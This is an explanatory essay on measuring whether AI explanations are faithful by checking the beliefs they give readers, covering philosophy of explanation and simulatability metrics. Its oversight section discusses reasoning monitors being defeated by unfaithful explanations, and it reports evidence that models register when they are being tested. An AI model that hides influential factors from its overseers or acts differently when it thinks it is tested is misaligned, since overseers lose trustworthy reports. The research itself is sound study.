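# Judging AI explanations by the beliefs they produce

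## What does it mean to judge a model's explanation by what its reader comes to believe?

An AI model can usually give an explanation of how it reached an answer. Researchers call the explanation faithful when it is true to the model, but they disagree about what that requires. They usually compare the explanation with the computation that produced the answer. Others judge it by whether its reader, who may be a person or a program, ends up with correct beliefs about what is going on inside the model or what it will do next.

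In a hypothetical example, a language model screens patient profiles for heart disease. One profile describes a man between 50 and 60 with chest pain but normal blood pressure, cholesterol and resting ECG. The model answers that he has heart disease and cites the chest pain. The next profile is identical except that the man is under 40, and the model answers that he does not have heart disease. The example is based on *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in which a model switches its answer between two heart patients who differ only in age.

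Suppose a doctor has seen the first answer and its explanation, and is asked what the model will answer for the younger man. He has the same chest pain, so she applies the reason the model gave and predicts heart disease. She is wrong, even though she read the explanation carefully. She will probably make the same mistake about other patients, because she expects the model to treat men with this profile alike at any age, and she has no reason to check whether it misses heart disease in younger people.

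Real models produce cases like this. Mayne and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The person was a white woman who had never married and who worked full-time as an executive manager. The model answered yes. Its long explanation turned on her occupation and also covered her age, her education and the gender wage gap, but left out race and marital status. When the researchers changed exactly those two attributes, to Black and divorced, the model answered no. Five other models, acting as readers, had all used the explanation to predict yes. Mayne and colleagues class the error as a "critical omission": the explanation lacks a feature that demonstrably affects the decision. (Because both attributes changed at once, the reversal does not show which of them mattered, only that the explanation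 gave no warning of either.)

### Kinds of explanation

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. According to Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers introduced it mainly to make models better at multi-step problems, so its use as an explanation is something of a by-product. For the heart patient, the model might discuss the ECG, the pain and the man's age at length before giving a diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues found that these traces averaged 722 words in the Qwen 3 family, compared with 135 for the explanations the same models addressed to the user.

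A *post-hoc rationale* is a justification that the model writes after giving its answer, so it cannot have helped to produce that answer. A chain of thought could have helped, although Sun warns that it too may only rationalise the answer. A reader may not be able to tell from the wording alone whether an explanation came before or after the answer. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether their prompts requested the explanation or the answer first.

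Some explanations are *lists of important input features*. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form as one score for each feature of the input. For the heart patient, chest pain could get a high score and age a score near zero. For text, the list is often shown as highlighted words. Usually a separate procedure computes the scores, for instance by deleting a word and measuring how much the model's output changes. A model can also write such a list itself, and the prompts in the heart disease test requested one.

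The newest kind is the *written description of an activation*. An activation is the list of numbers that holds a model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models as a pair. The first turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the second tries to rebuild the original numbers from the English alone. The description comes from the studied model's internal state rather than its output, so one taken while it processed the heart patient's profile might mention a middle-aged man and a likely positive diagnosis, regardless of what the model then wrote to the doctor.

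### The computation standard, plausibility and the belief standard

Much of the vocabulary for judging explanations goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg. They complained that researchers on language systems kept conflating separate qualities, and they insisted on distinguishing two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg credit these definitions to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and they trace the term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. But later work tends to cite their version, including Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch's survey of more than 110 explanation methods, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024).

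Their definition of faithfulness is the *computation standard*: an explanation is faithful when it matches the process that produced the model's output. The heart disease explanation does badly by this standard, though it is hard to tell how badly. The switch of answer shows that age made a difference to the model, at least for a man with this profile, so an explanation that omits age leaves out part of the process. The two answers cannot show whether the chest pain also played a part, because both men have it. Testing that would require changing the pain while holding age fixed, or looking inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation approximates the process and so loses information. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue for degrees of faithfulness instead.

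The same explanation does well on *plausibility*. Most people would expect it to mention chest pain, and the second patient doesn't affect how convincing it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers who ask people to rate explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst case.

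On the *belief standard*, an explanation is faithful when it gives its reader correct beliefs about the model's state or future behaviour. Mayne and colleagues adopt a version of this for behaviour, on which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The heart disease explanation fails because the doctor used it and predicted wrongly. But the verdict depends on the reader. A cardiologist who knows how steeply heart risk rises with age might guess that the model uses age, even if the explanation doesn't mention it, and predict that the model's answer would change for the younger man. Another doctor might have wrongly predicted the same answer for both men before reading any explanation. To account for what readers would have predicted anyway, measurements usually compare their predictions with and without the explanation.

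The belief standard is easily confused with plausibility because both involve a reader. Plausibility is the reader's opinion of the explanation, whereas under the belief standard somebody checks the reader's beliefs about the model against the model itself. The doctor may find the chest pain explanation excellent and still wrongly predict the model's answer for the next patient. If the model had instead written that it looks at age and hardly anything else, she might well have thought this poor medicine but predicted its answers accurately.

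The belief standard is more closely related to the computation standard. Jacovi and Goldberg list a faithfulness test, used by other researchers, in which people see only an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output. Under the computation standard, a correct prediction is evidence that the explanation matches the model's process, whereas an explanation is faithful under the belief standard because it Leads the reader to a correct belief.

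An explanation can accurately record part of a model's computation and still give readers a false belief about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how this can happen. Some systems have one component that selects words from the input and a second that predicts from only those words. Researchers accept the selection as faithful because it is exactly what the second component received. But the first component may have already made the decision and encoded it in its selection, with commas standing for one answer and full stops for the other. People who see the selected words assume that their content led to the answer, so they misunderstand how the model reached it.

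All these beliefs are about the model, not about whether the man really has heart disease. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested answered only about 48% to 61% of the heart disease questions correctly, so a reader who could predict every answer would know the model very well but still know little about which patients have the disease.

### Beliefs about behaviour and beliefs about internal state

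The doctor's prediction about the younger man can be checked by running the model on his profile, which requires no theory of what happens inside the model. Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the check may need more than one run, but repeating it takes little effort. In one of the car-crash dilemmas that Mayne and colleagues used, the explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was that it had picked its option arbitrarily. One more answer could not show whether that was true, so the researchers would have had to repeat the question many times.

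Readers also form beliefs about a model's internal state. The doctor may come to think that the model weighed the pain above everything else, or that it took the profile for a real patient and not a test question. Models sometimes register the difference. In the same experiments, four of the explanations from Google's Gemini 3 Pro included a remark that the diabetes questions seemed to come from a well-known public dataset. The researchers collected more than 145,000 explanations, and a reader who finds no such remark in one of them cannot conclude that the model had no such suspicion.

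Researchers can record a model's activations exactly, but they cannot read the meaning directly from the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model's beliefs are unobservable, so they have no ground truth for a description such as "the model suspects a test". They checked such descriptions indirectly. If the descriptions do detect suspicion, they should mention it more often on test material than in ordinary use, and less often once someone rewrites a test to look realistic. Both predictions held. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, reports signs of suspicion on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of real conversations.

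*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that these checks cannot establish a belief, because an internal state that encoded only the artificial look of a prompt, or the formatting typical of benchmarks, would rise and fall in the same way. The objection seems right, though the figures are still good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. They are much weaker evidence that "believes it is being tested" correctly describes that difference.

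Some claims in a description are much easier to check than others. In an example from Anthropic, a description said that the text the model was reading included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can read the text and see that the phrase is not there. A claim about what the model is planning can't be checked this way, but researchers can sometimes test it by using it to predict behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. When they added it at sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. Most claims about internal state have not been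 tested even this much, so a reader who accepts one is usually taking it on trust.

### Why it matters for oversight

People decide whether to trust a model partly from what it tells them about itself. Lyu and colleagues give the example of computer-aided diagnosis, where seeing the symptoms behind a prediction could help a clinician judge when to rely on it. They also cite research in which users trusted a model's decision because it came with an explanation, whatever the explanation contained. In other studies they cite, on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit, unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender and lead users to think the model harmless. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, which tests three widely used commercial models on medical reasoning, raises the same worry about patients and clinicians who trust coherent but misleading explanations.

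AI developers read models' explanations too, and several proposals for keeping advanced models safe rely on people or other models checking a system's written reasoning for signs of deception or other bad conduct. Such an overseer is much like the doctor, who had no reason to look at younger patients because the explanation mentioned only chest pain. Mayne and colleagues warn that if the written reasoning is systematically unfaithful, this oversight offers only an illusion of transparency. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

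## Why might a reader's beliefs be the right standard?

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the most influential twentieth-century account of what makes an explanation good. According to *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took a scientific explanation to be a sound argument that derives an event from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. Whether an explanation passes his test depends only on the argument and the facts, not on who reads it or what they already know. The computation standard also leaves out the reader. For instance, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) treats faithfulness as a verdict about the model alone.

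The belief standard is closer to the rival pragmatic theories of explanation, which treat an explanation as something one person gives to another.

### Pragmatic theories of explanation

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argued that the word "explains" is radically context-dependent. He took explanations to be answers to why-questions, and the same sentence can express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, or why he ate the apple and not something else. The context also determines what kind of information is relevant. An engineer who asks why a conductor in a power station is warped may want to know what bent it, or what purpose the bent shape serves. Van Fraassen concluded that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, whereas earlier philosophers had considered only the theory and the fact.

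Matti Sintonen describes Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory as centred on the act of explaining rather than the resulting text. Achinstein later claimed that every explanation is pragmatic, but *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* argues that he never undermined Hempel's distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanations.

*A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (Gärdenfors, 1980) gives the version closest to the belief standard. Gärdenfors judges an explanation relative to a "knowledge situation", roughly what a particular person believes at the time. The explanation has to raise the probability of the thing explained in a non-trivial way. The person usually already knows that the thing happened, so the test is whether the explanation would have made it less surprising, given what they believed before they found out.

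An obvious weakness of these theories is that if context decides what counts as relevant, perhaps anything can explain anything. Kitcher and Salmon (1987) pressed this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. They imagined a relation of "astral influence", under which the positions of the planets would explain the time of someone's death. A defender can reply that modern science recognises no such relation, but then current science does far more than the theory to separate explanations from non-explanations.

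### From "because" to belief

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) deals with this weakness by specifying the relevant relation in advance. An answer to a why-question claims that one thing really caused another, and the rest of the account follows from a mathematical model of two people talking.

In Harding and colleagues' main example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Bob knows that Alice gets a tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if something else tanned her, such as a visit to a tanning salon, but he doesn't know which of these things happened. Five of the eight combinations of Rome, sun and salon produce a tan. The example doesn't specify the probabilities, so suppose that Bob finds all five equally likely.

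| In Rome? | Sunny in Rome? | Salon? | After "I was in Rome" | After "because I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Yes | No | Yes | Possible | Ruled out |
| Yes | Yes | No | Possible | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |

Before Alice answers, Rome is sunny in three of the five situations, so Bob's probability of sun there is 3/5. If she just mentioned that she had been in Rome, three situations would remain, two of them sunny, and his probability would rise only to 2/3. But she gives Rome as the reason for her tan. Rome can't be the reason if it rained the whole time and she tanned at the salon, so Bob rules out that situation too. The two that remain are both sunny, so his probability of sun rises to 1, even though Alice didn't mention the weather. His probability that she went to the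 salon falls from 4/5 to 1/2.

In this example, Bob is what Harding and colleagues call a *literal listener*. He rules out every situation in which the statement would be false and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

Next they model the *speaker*. Alice knows the real situation and can work out how a literal listener would respond to each statement she might make. His response leads him to an action, which earns a reward that depends on the real situation. Alice favours the statement with the highest expected reward for him after subtracting a penalty for long or hard-to-understand words. Formally, her probability of choosing a statement is proportional to exp(β × (expected reward − penalty)), where a large β means that she nearly always picks the best one. Harding and colleagues assume that she knows the truth and wants only to help, which may not be true of an explainer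 with its own incentives.

The last participant is a *pragmatic listener*, who considers why Alice said one thing and not another. Suppose Bob turns up late, finds his friend Charlie cross with him, and wonders whether Charlie also minds that Bob forgot his birthday. Alice, who has time to name only one cause, says Charlie is cross because Bob was late. Bob already knew this, and it is true whether or not the birthday matters, so a literal listener learns nothing. A pragmatic listener reasons that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, and concludes that it didn't.

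The doctor in the heart disease example made the same kind of inference. The model's explanation included chest pain but not age, so she inferred that age made no difference. That would often be sensible with a helpful and well-informed human colleague, but it goes wrong when the explainer leaves out things that matter.

### The manipulation game

Alice often can't know what Bob will do with her answer. For such cases Harding and colleagues propose a general test of whether he has learned something useful about causes, which they call the *manipulation game*. (Manipulation here means intervening on a system, not deceiving anyone.)

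A house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought but not about how fires start. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: the roof alone decides whether a house burns, the drought alone does, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In the game, he chooses whether to change the roof or the drought. His score is the probability, across all the circumstances that might arise, that the change would affect whether a house burns. Suppose that 20% of houses have thatched roofs and that droughts occur 60% of the time, independently of the roofs.

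| Bob's choice | Roof alone | Drought alone | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the roof | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Change the drought | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For example, if a fire needs both, changing the roof matters only during a drought, so it scores 0.6. Both choices average 0.5 across the four possibilities, so Bob has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose a fire in fact needs both a drought and a thatched roof. Without an explanation, Bob picks at random and scores 0.4 on average. If Alice says the house burned because its roof was thatched, he can rule out "drought alone", so he chooses to change the roof and scores 0.6. If she says it burned because of the drought, he rules out "roof alone", chooses to change the drought, and scores 0.2. Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected reward with it minus his expected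 reward without it. The goodness is therefore +0.2 for citing the roof and −0.2 for citing the drought.

Both statements are true and name a real cause of the fire, yet Bob would have been better off hearing nothing than hearing about the drought. A pragmatic listener would end up with even worse beliefs. He reasons that a helpful Alice would cite the drought only if it were enough to cause a fire, with or without a thatched roof, so he rules out the possibility that is true. This seems to me the biggest problem with using accuracy alone as a standard, because checking each statement against the causes of the fire would not reveal that one of them misleads the listener.

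Harding and colleagues point out that the model's advice fits how people explain things. In several experiments, people preferred to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed several causes together, and the usual one when any single cause was enough. In other experiments, listeners could infer how the causes combined from which one was cited.

Unlike the belief standard, the goodness score rewards successful action. Two explanations can rule out equally many possibilities while only one of them helps with the decision at hand. For the score to work as a belief standard, the listener's "action" must be a prediction or another answer about the model, rewarded when correct.

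### Are the explanatory facts independent of the reader?

Michael Strevens, in a 2008 book that Harding and colleagues quote, accepts that philosophers of explanation must sometimes study how scientists communicate, "just as an astronomer might study atmospheric distortion". The astronomer studies the distortion in order to see past it to the stars. On this view, the cause of Alice's tan is the same whoever asks about it, and her choice of words can only make the facts easier or harder to see. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI models. If an explanation is faithful when one doctor reads it and unfaithful when another does, its faithfulness seems to be partly a fact about the doctors.

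Harding and colleagues reply that the facts alone don't determine which explanation to give. They borrow an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, because each cites a different cause of the same death. Which cause is worth citing depends on whether the audience is a jury or a team of engineers.

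Strevens could accept all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, traditional theories can allow people's interests to determine which question they ask. The threat would come if interests also determined whether an answer explains anything. Harding and colleagues don't go that far, since they think Bob's interests affect how good it is to say that Rome caused the tan, but not whether it did. Strevens might call that a theory of good communication rather than explanation, but good communication is much of what an overseer wants from a model's account of itself. The objection does show that a belief standard still needs the facts, because somebody has to check whether the reader's beliefs are correct.

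### Can information reduce surprise without explaining?

In Wesley Salmon's 1971 example, a man named John Jones regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so it follows logically that Jones won't. Someone might know that the pills prevent pregnancy but not that men can't become pregnant. Learning that Jones takes them would make it less surprising to her that he doesn't become pregnant, which meets Gärdenfors's condition. But the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because his chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them. Salmon argued that irrelevant information is harmless in an argument "but fatal in explanations".

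This is a serious problem for a careless belief standard, because the listener ends up correctly believing that Jones will not become pregnant.

Harding and colleagues reply that "because" has to assert a real causal dependence. "Jones is not pregnant because he takes the pills" is false, even if it reassures the listener. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Explanations and Causal Beliefs* (1990), Gärdenfors also added an account of causation, but he defined causation in terms of a person's state of belief. Harding and colleagues treat it as a fact about the situation, which the listener may be wrong about.

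That settles what the sentence means, but not fully how to score it. Their goodness formula has no separate term for truth, so a false "because" that happened to improve the listener's choices would still score well. A belief standard therefore needs to ask the listener more questions as a further safeguard. Salmon's example looks like a success if we ask only about what actually happened. But if someone asks the listener what would happen if Jones stopped taking the pills, she will wrongly say that he might become pregnant.

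### Must an explanation follow the model's own steps?

The objection most specific to AI comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that the intermediate values it specifies at each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer for a given set of inputs.

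Two computer programs might sort lists of numbers in different ways. One repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers, and the other splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Someone who mixes up the two will still predict every output correctly, but she will misjudge how long they take on a long list and won't know where to look if one breaks. The problem is more serious with a neural network, because an explanation that predicts the outputs on familiar inputs for the wrong reasons may fail on unfamiliar ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations in terms of things that exist in the network. They contrast these with "epistemic" explanations, which make a system more predictable to somebody but may have little basis in reality.

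The best reply is that the belief standard covers beliefs about a model's internal state as well as predictions of its outputs. Asking the person with the sorting programs which one splits the list in half would reveal her mistake. With enough such questions, a test of the reader's beliefs comes close to a test of the explanation's faithfulness. It also becomes just as hard to carry out, because the tester has to know the right answers.

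Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give the reader a considerable role. They argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to use the explanation for, and they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. This is consistent with their main point, because the network still determines what is true at whatever level of detail the reader chooses.

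Their definition is also hard to apply to the explanations most people see. "He has heart disease because of his chest pain" specifies no values for any layer. To compare it with the network, we first have to decide what it implies about how the network works, and that requires an assumption about how a reader would interpret it.

Disagreement remains over a false account of the model's steps that still leads readers to the right answer to every question anyone asks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call that account unfaithful. Under the belief standard, it would pass until someone asked a question that it led readers to answer wrongly.

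### A middle position

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg require an explanation to correctly describe the causal steps behind the model's decision, which they call causal attribution. Readers also see intentions in those steps, as people do even with animated shapes on a screen, which they call social attribution. The explanation must also be "aligned", meaning that the model behaves as those readers suppose.

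They use a fictional film review to illustrate how an accurate highlight can mislead a reader. The reviewer found a film about Iranian history interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The system that classifies the review as positive or negative has the two components described earlier, one to select words and one to answer from them. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, which in effect determines the answer. But its developers trained it to imitate the words that people highlight, so it passes on "disappointed", and the second component answers "negative" from that word. The highlight is accurate, but a reader will wrongly conclude that the reviewer's disappointment determined the answer, when changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made it positive.

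Jacovi and Goldberg warn that testing whether people can predict a model's decisions will not necessarily detect such cases. It depends on which decisions people are asked to predict. A reader who sees "disappointed" will correctly predict "negative" for the original review, but will probably make the same prediction for the Hawaii version, where it is wrong.

They also looked for signs that real systems could hide information in their highlights. For one system that judged film reviews, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. It correctly predicted the system's decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system used the positions, only that nothing prevented it from doing so.

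They propose changing the system to suit what readers expect, because they think more convincing explanations would not help readers, who want to understand the decision rather than be persuaded of it. The system would decide from the full text, select some words to highlight, and then check that those words alone lead to the same decision. A reader could safely take the highlighted words as evidence for the decision, but not as a complete list of what influenced it.

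This position is stricter than the belief standard, since an inaccurate description would fail even if it left every reader with correct beliefs. It also depends on the reader, as the belief standard does. One person may take a highlight as a summary made before the decision and another as evidence gathered afterwards, and the same system can't match both interpretations.

### What a belief standard must specify

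Anyone who applies a belief standard has to say who the reader is, what the reader believed beforehand, which questions to ask afterwards and how to score the answers. Changing any of these can change the verdict on the same explanation.

When Alice says that Charlie is cross because Bob was late, a literal reader still thinks there is a 50% chance that the birthday matters, while a pragmatic reader rules that out. It is hard to decide which kind of reader's beliefs should be the standard.

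Prior beliefs matter just as much. If Bob had already known that Alice was in Rome, his probability of sun would have started at 2/3 instead of 3/5, so her answer would have taught him less. If he had heard that it rained in Rome all week, he would have known that something else had tanned her, and her answer would have contradicted what he knew.

The choice of questions can make a good explanation look useless. Alice's answer about Rome scores zero in the manipulation game because the game tests only how Rome, sun and salon combine to produce a tan, which Bob already knew. The same answer scores much higher if someone asks Bob about the weather.

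Even then, the result depends on the scoring rule. Bob's probability of 3/5 would already have led him to guess correctly that Rome was sunny. If the rule counts only right and wrong guesses, Alice's explanation doesn't improve his score. If it uses the squared distance between his probability and the truth, his error falls from 0.16 to 0.

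## How can the correctness of those beliefs be measured?

Researchers check a reader's beliefs about a model's behaviour by asking the reader to predict what the model will do, and then running the model. They call a model *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes this idea from a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Mayne and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton (2018) for the view that people mainly use explanations to learn how a model generalises around a given input.

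In 2020, researchers usually scored a written explanation by how closely its wording matched an explanation that a person had written. Hase and colleagues pointed out that if the right answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A will score higher than one that argues for B, even though it can't account for the model's answer. They instead tested whether the explanation helped a reader predict the model's answer, but their readers predicted the answer to the same question that the explanation was about.

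In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked readers to predict a model's answers to *counterfactuals*, which are changed versions of the original input. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has given the reader a correct belief about the model, even though not all birds can fly. The researchers used counterfactuals instead of the original input for two reasons. An explanation often contains the answer it explains, so predicting that answer may be trivial. It would also be tedious to read a separate explanation for every input in order to understand the model.

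### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two measures. One is *precision*, the fraction of counterfactuals on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only those where the explanation supports a prediction. Suppose the explanation is "all birds can fly" and the reader is asked whether sparrows, penguins and bats can fly. The explanation supports no prediction about bats, so that question isn't counted. The reader predicts that sparrows and penguins can both fly. If the model says that sparrows can but penguins can't, the precision is 1/2.

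*Generality* is the variety of the counterfactuals that remain, defined as one minus the average similarity between pairs. One similarity measure Chen and colleagues used is the proportion of words that two counterfactuals share. Apart from "can", the questions "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" contain three different words and share one, so their similarity is 1/3 and the generality is 2/3. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it supports predictions about a wider range of questions.

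Judging explanations by precision alone would favour those so narrow that they support few predictions. In Chen and colleagues' data the two measures were practically uncorrelated, so neither can replace the other.

It is often unclear whether an explanation supports a prediction. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would compare turtles with sharks, and others thought they couldn't. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation implied one, using their own general knowledge to fill any gaps. Even so, the annotators agreed only moderately on factual questions, and less on a task about which of two replies a model would prefer.

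To test the precision measure, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had originally answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the measure can detect explanations that are badly wrong, but not that it can distinguish between two reasonably good ones.

These definitions work best when there are only a few possible answers. If the model writes a summary or a story, no reader will predict the exact text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) adapts precision by letting the reader infer a set of possible outputs and counting how often the model's actual output falls within it. A vague explanation could score well by ruling out almost nothing, so a counterfactual counts only if the explanation greatly narrows the set.

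### The simulation test

Mayne and colleagues' test on heart patients has four steps:

1. The model diagnoses a patient and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, which is another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features.
3. A reader sees the first patient, the model's diagnosis and the second patient, and predicts the model's diagnosis of the second. The reader then makes another prediction with the explanation available.
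4. The researchers run the model on the second patient and score both predictions.

A single pair of patients shows little, because the reader may guess correctly by chance. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and averaged the accuracy of five language models acting as readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the same two phases with people as well as models. People may remember their first prediction when they make the second. When Hase and colleagues acted as readers themselves, they avoided this by never showing anyone the same example under two conditions.

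The simplest score is the *simulatability gain*:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The gain can't be large if the reader was nearly always right to begin with. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Largest possible gain | NSG |
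|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −100% |

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, her errors per 100 predictions fall from 30 to 20, a reduction of one third. If they raise it from 0.90 to 0.95, her errors fall from 10 to 5. The raw gain is half as large, but the explanations remove half of the errors. Someone who will act on every prediction might care about the raw gain, since it determines how many mistakes she avoids. NSG, which measures the share of errors removed, is better for comparing explanations when the readers started from different levels of accuracy.

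NSG can't exceed 100%, but it can fall far below zero. A ten-point drop in accuracy gives an NSG of −100% if the reader started at 0.90, compared with −33% if the reader started at 0.70. NSG also becomes noisy when the reader starts near perfect accuracy. With 100 predictions and a starting accuracy of 0.98, one more correct prediction raises NSG by 50 percentage points.

### What the reader could have predicted anyway

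Chen and colleagues' precision has no baseline, since their readers made predictions only with the explanation. A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same readers would have been right without the explanation. Predictions made without an explanation were often right in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, where their average accuracy was between 64% and 75% across the 18 models tested.

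The measured gain also depends on what the reader sees in the baseline condition. Mayne and colleagues normally showed the model's answer to the original question, but in one experiment they withheld it and showed only the counterfactual. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model whose explanations had done poorly in the main test, then had the largest gain in its family, probably because it gives nearly the same answer to everything. A reader can learn that from seeing one answer, so when the baseline omits the answer, the gain attributed to the explanation includes information that came from the answer.

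Even with a good baseline, the gain may not come from information specific to the model. Without explanations, the readers too often predicted that the model would change its answer, so almost any argument for the original answer might have made them more cautious about predicting a change. As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. If the original explanations contain information specific to the model, the replacements should help less.

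### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also improve predictions by stating the answer, which Hase and colleagues call *leakage*. One of their questions was what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation was that "you are likely to be exhausted", and "exhaustion" was one of the options. A reader could pick the model's answer from this without learning anything about why the model chose it.

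To correct for leakage, Hase and colleagues obtained a further prediction from a reader who saw the explanation without the question. If that reader could still predict the answer, they classed the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the average of the two:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking)

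The adjusted score gives equal weight to explanations that leak and those that don't, however many are in each group. This makes a large difference because most explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimated that even human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Suppose 90 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 don't leak and lower it by 10 points. The average gain across all 100 explanations is 8 points, but the adjusted score is zero.

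The correction reversed the ranking of one system's explanations and people's explanations in the paper's results. On a set of commonsense questions, the reader correctly predicted 92% of the system's answers from its explanations and 90% of people's answers from theirs. After the correction, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the system's scored −1.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

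Leakage is less of a problem in tests like Mayne and colleagues', where the reader has to predict the model's answer to a different question. The reader already knows the model's original answer even in the baseline condition, so an explanation that repeats it adds nothing.

### Choosing the counterfactuals

Poorly chosen counterfactuals are probably the easiest way to get a misleading result. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using changes that were too small, incoherent, or dependent on knowledge missing from the explanation.

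Many tests change one concept at a time, so they can miss explanations that are wrong about how features combine. For instance, a model might treat chest pain as serious only in older patients. A test that never changes pain and age together may not reveal whether the reader has understood this. Other tests insert random words into the question, most of which are irrelevant to the answer.

Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, it generated a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after the age of 40. The reader has no sensible way to predict a model's answer about her, and we would learn little from that answer about how the model handles real patients' records.

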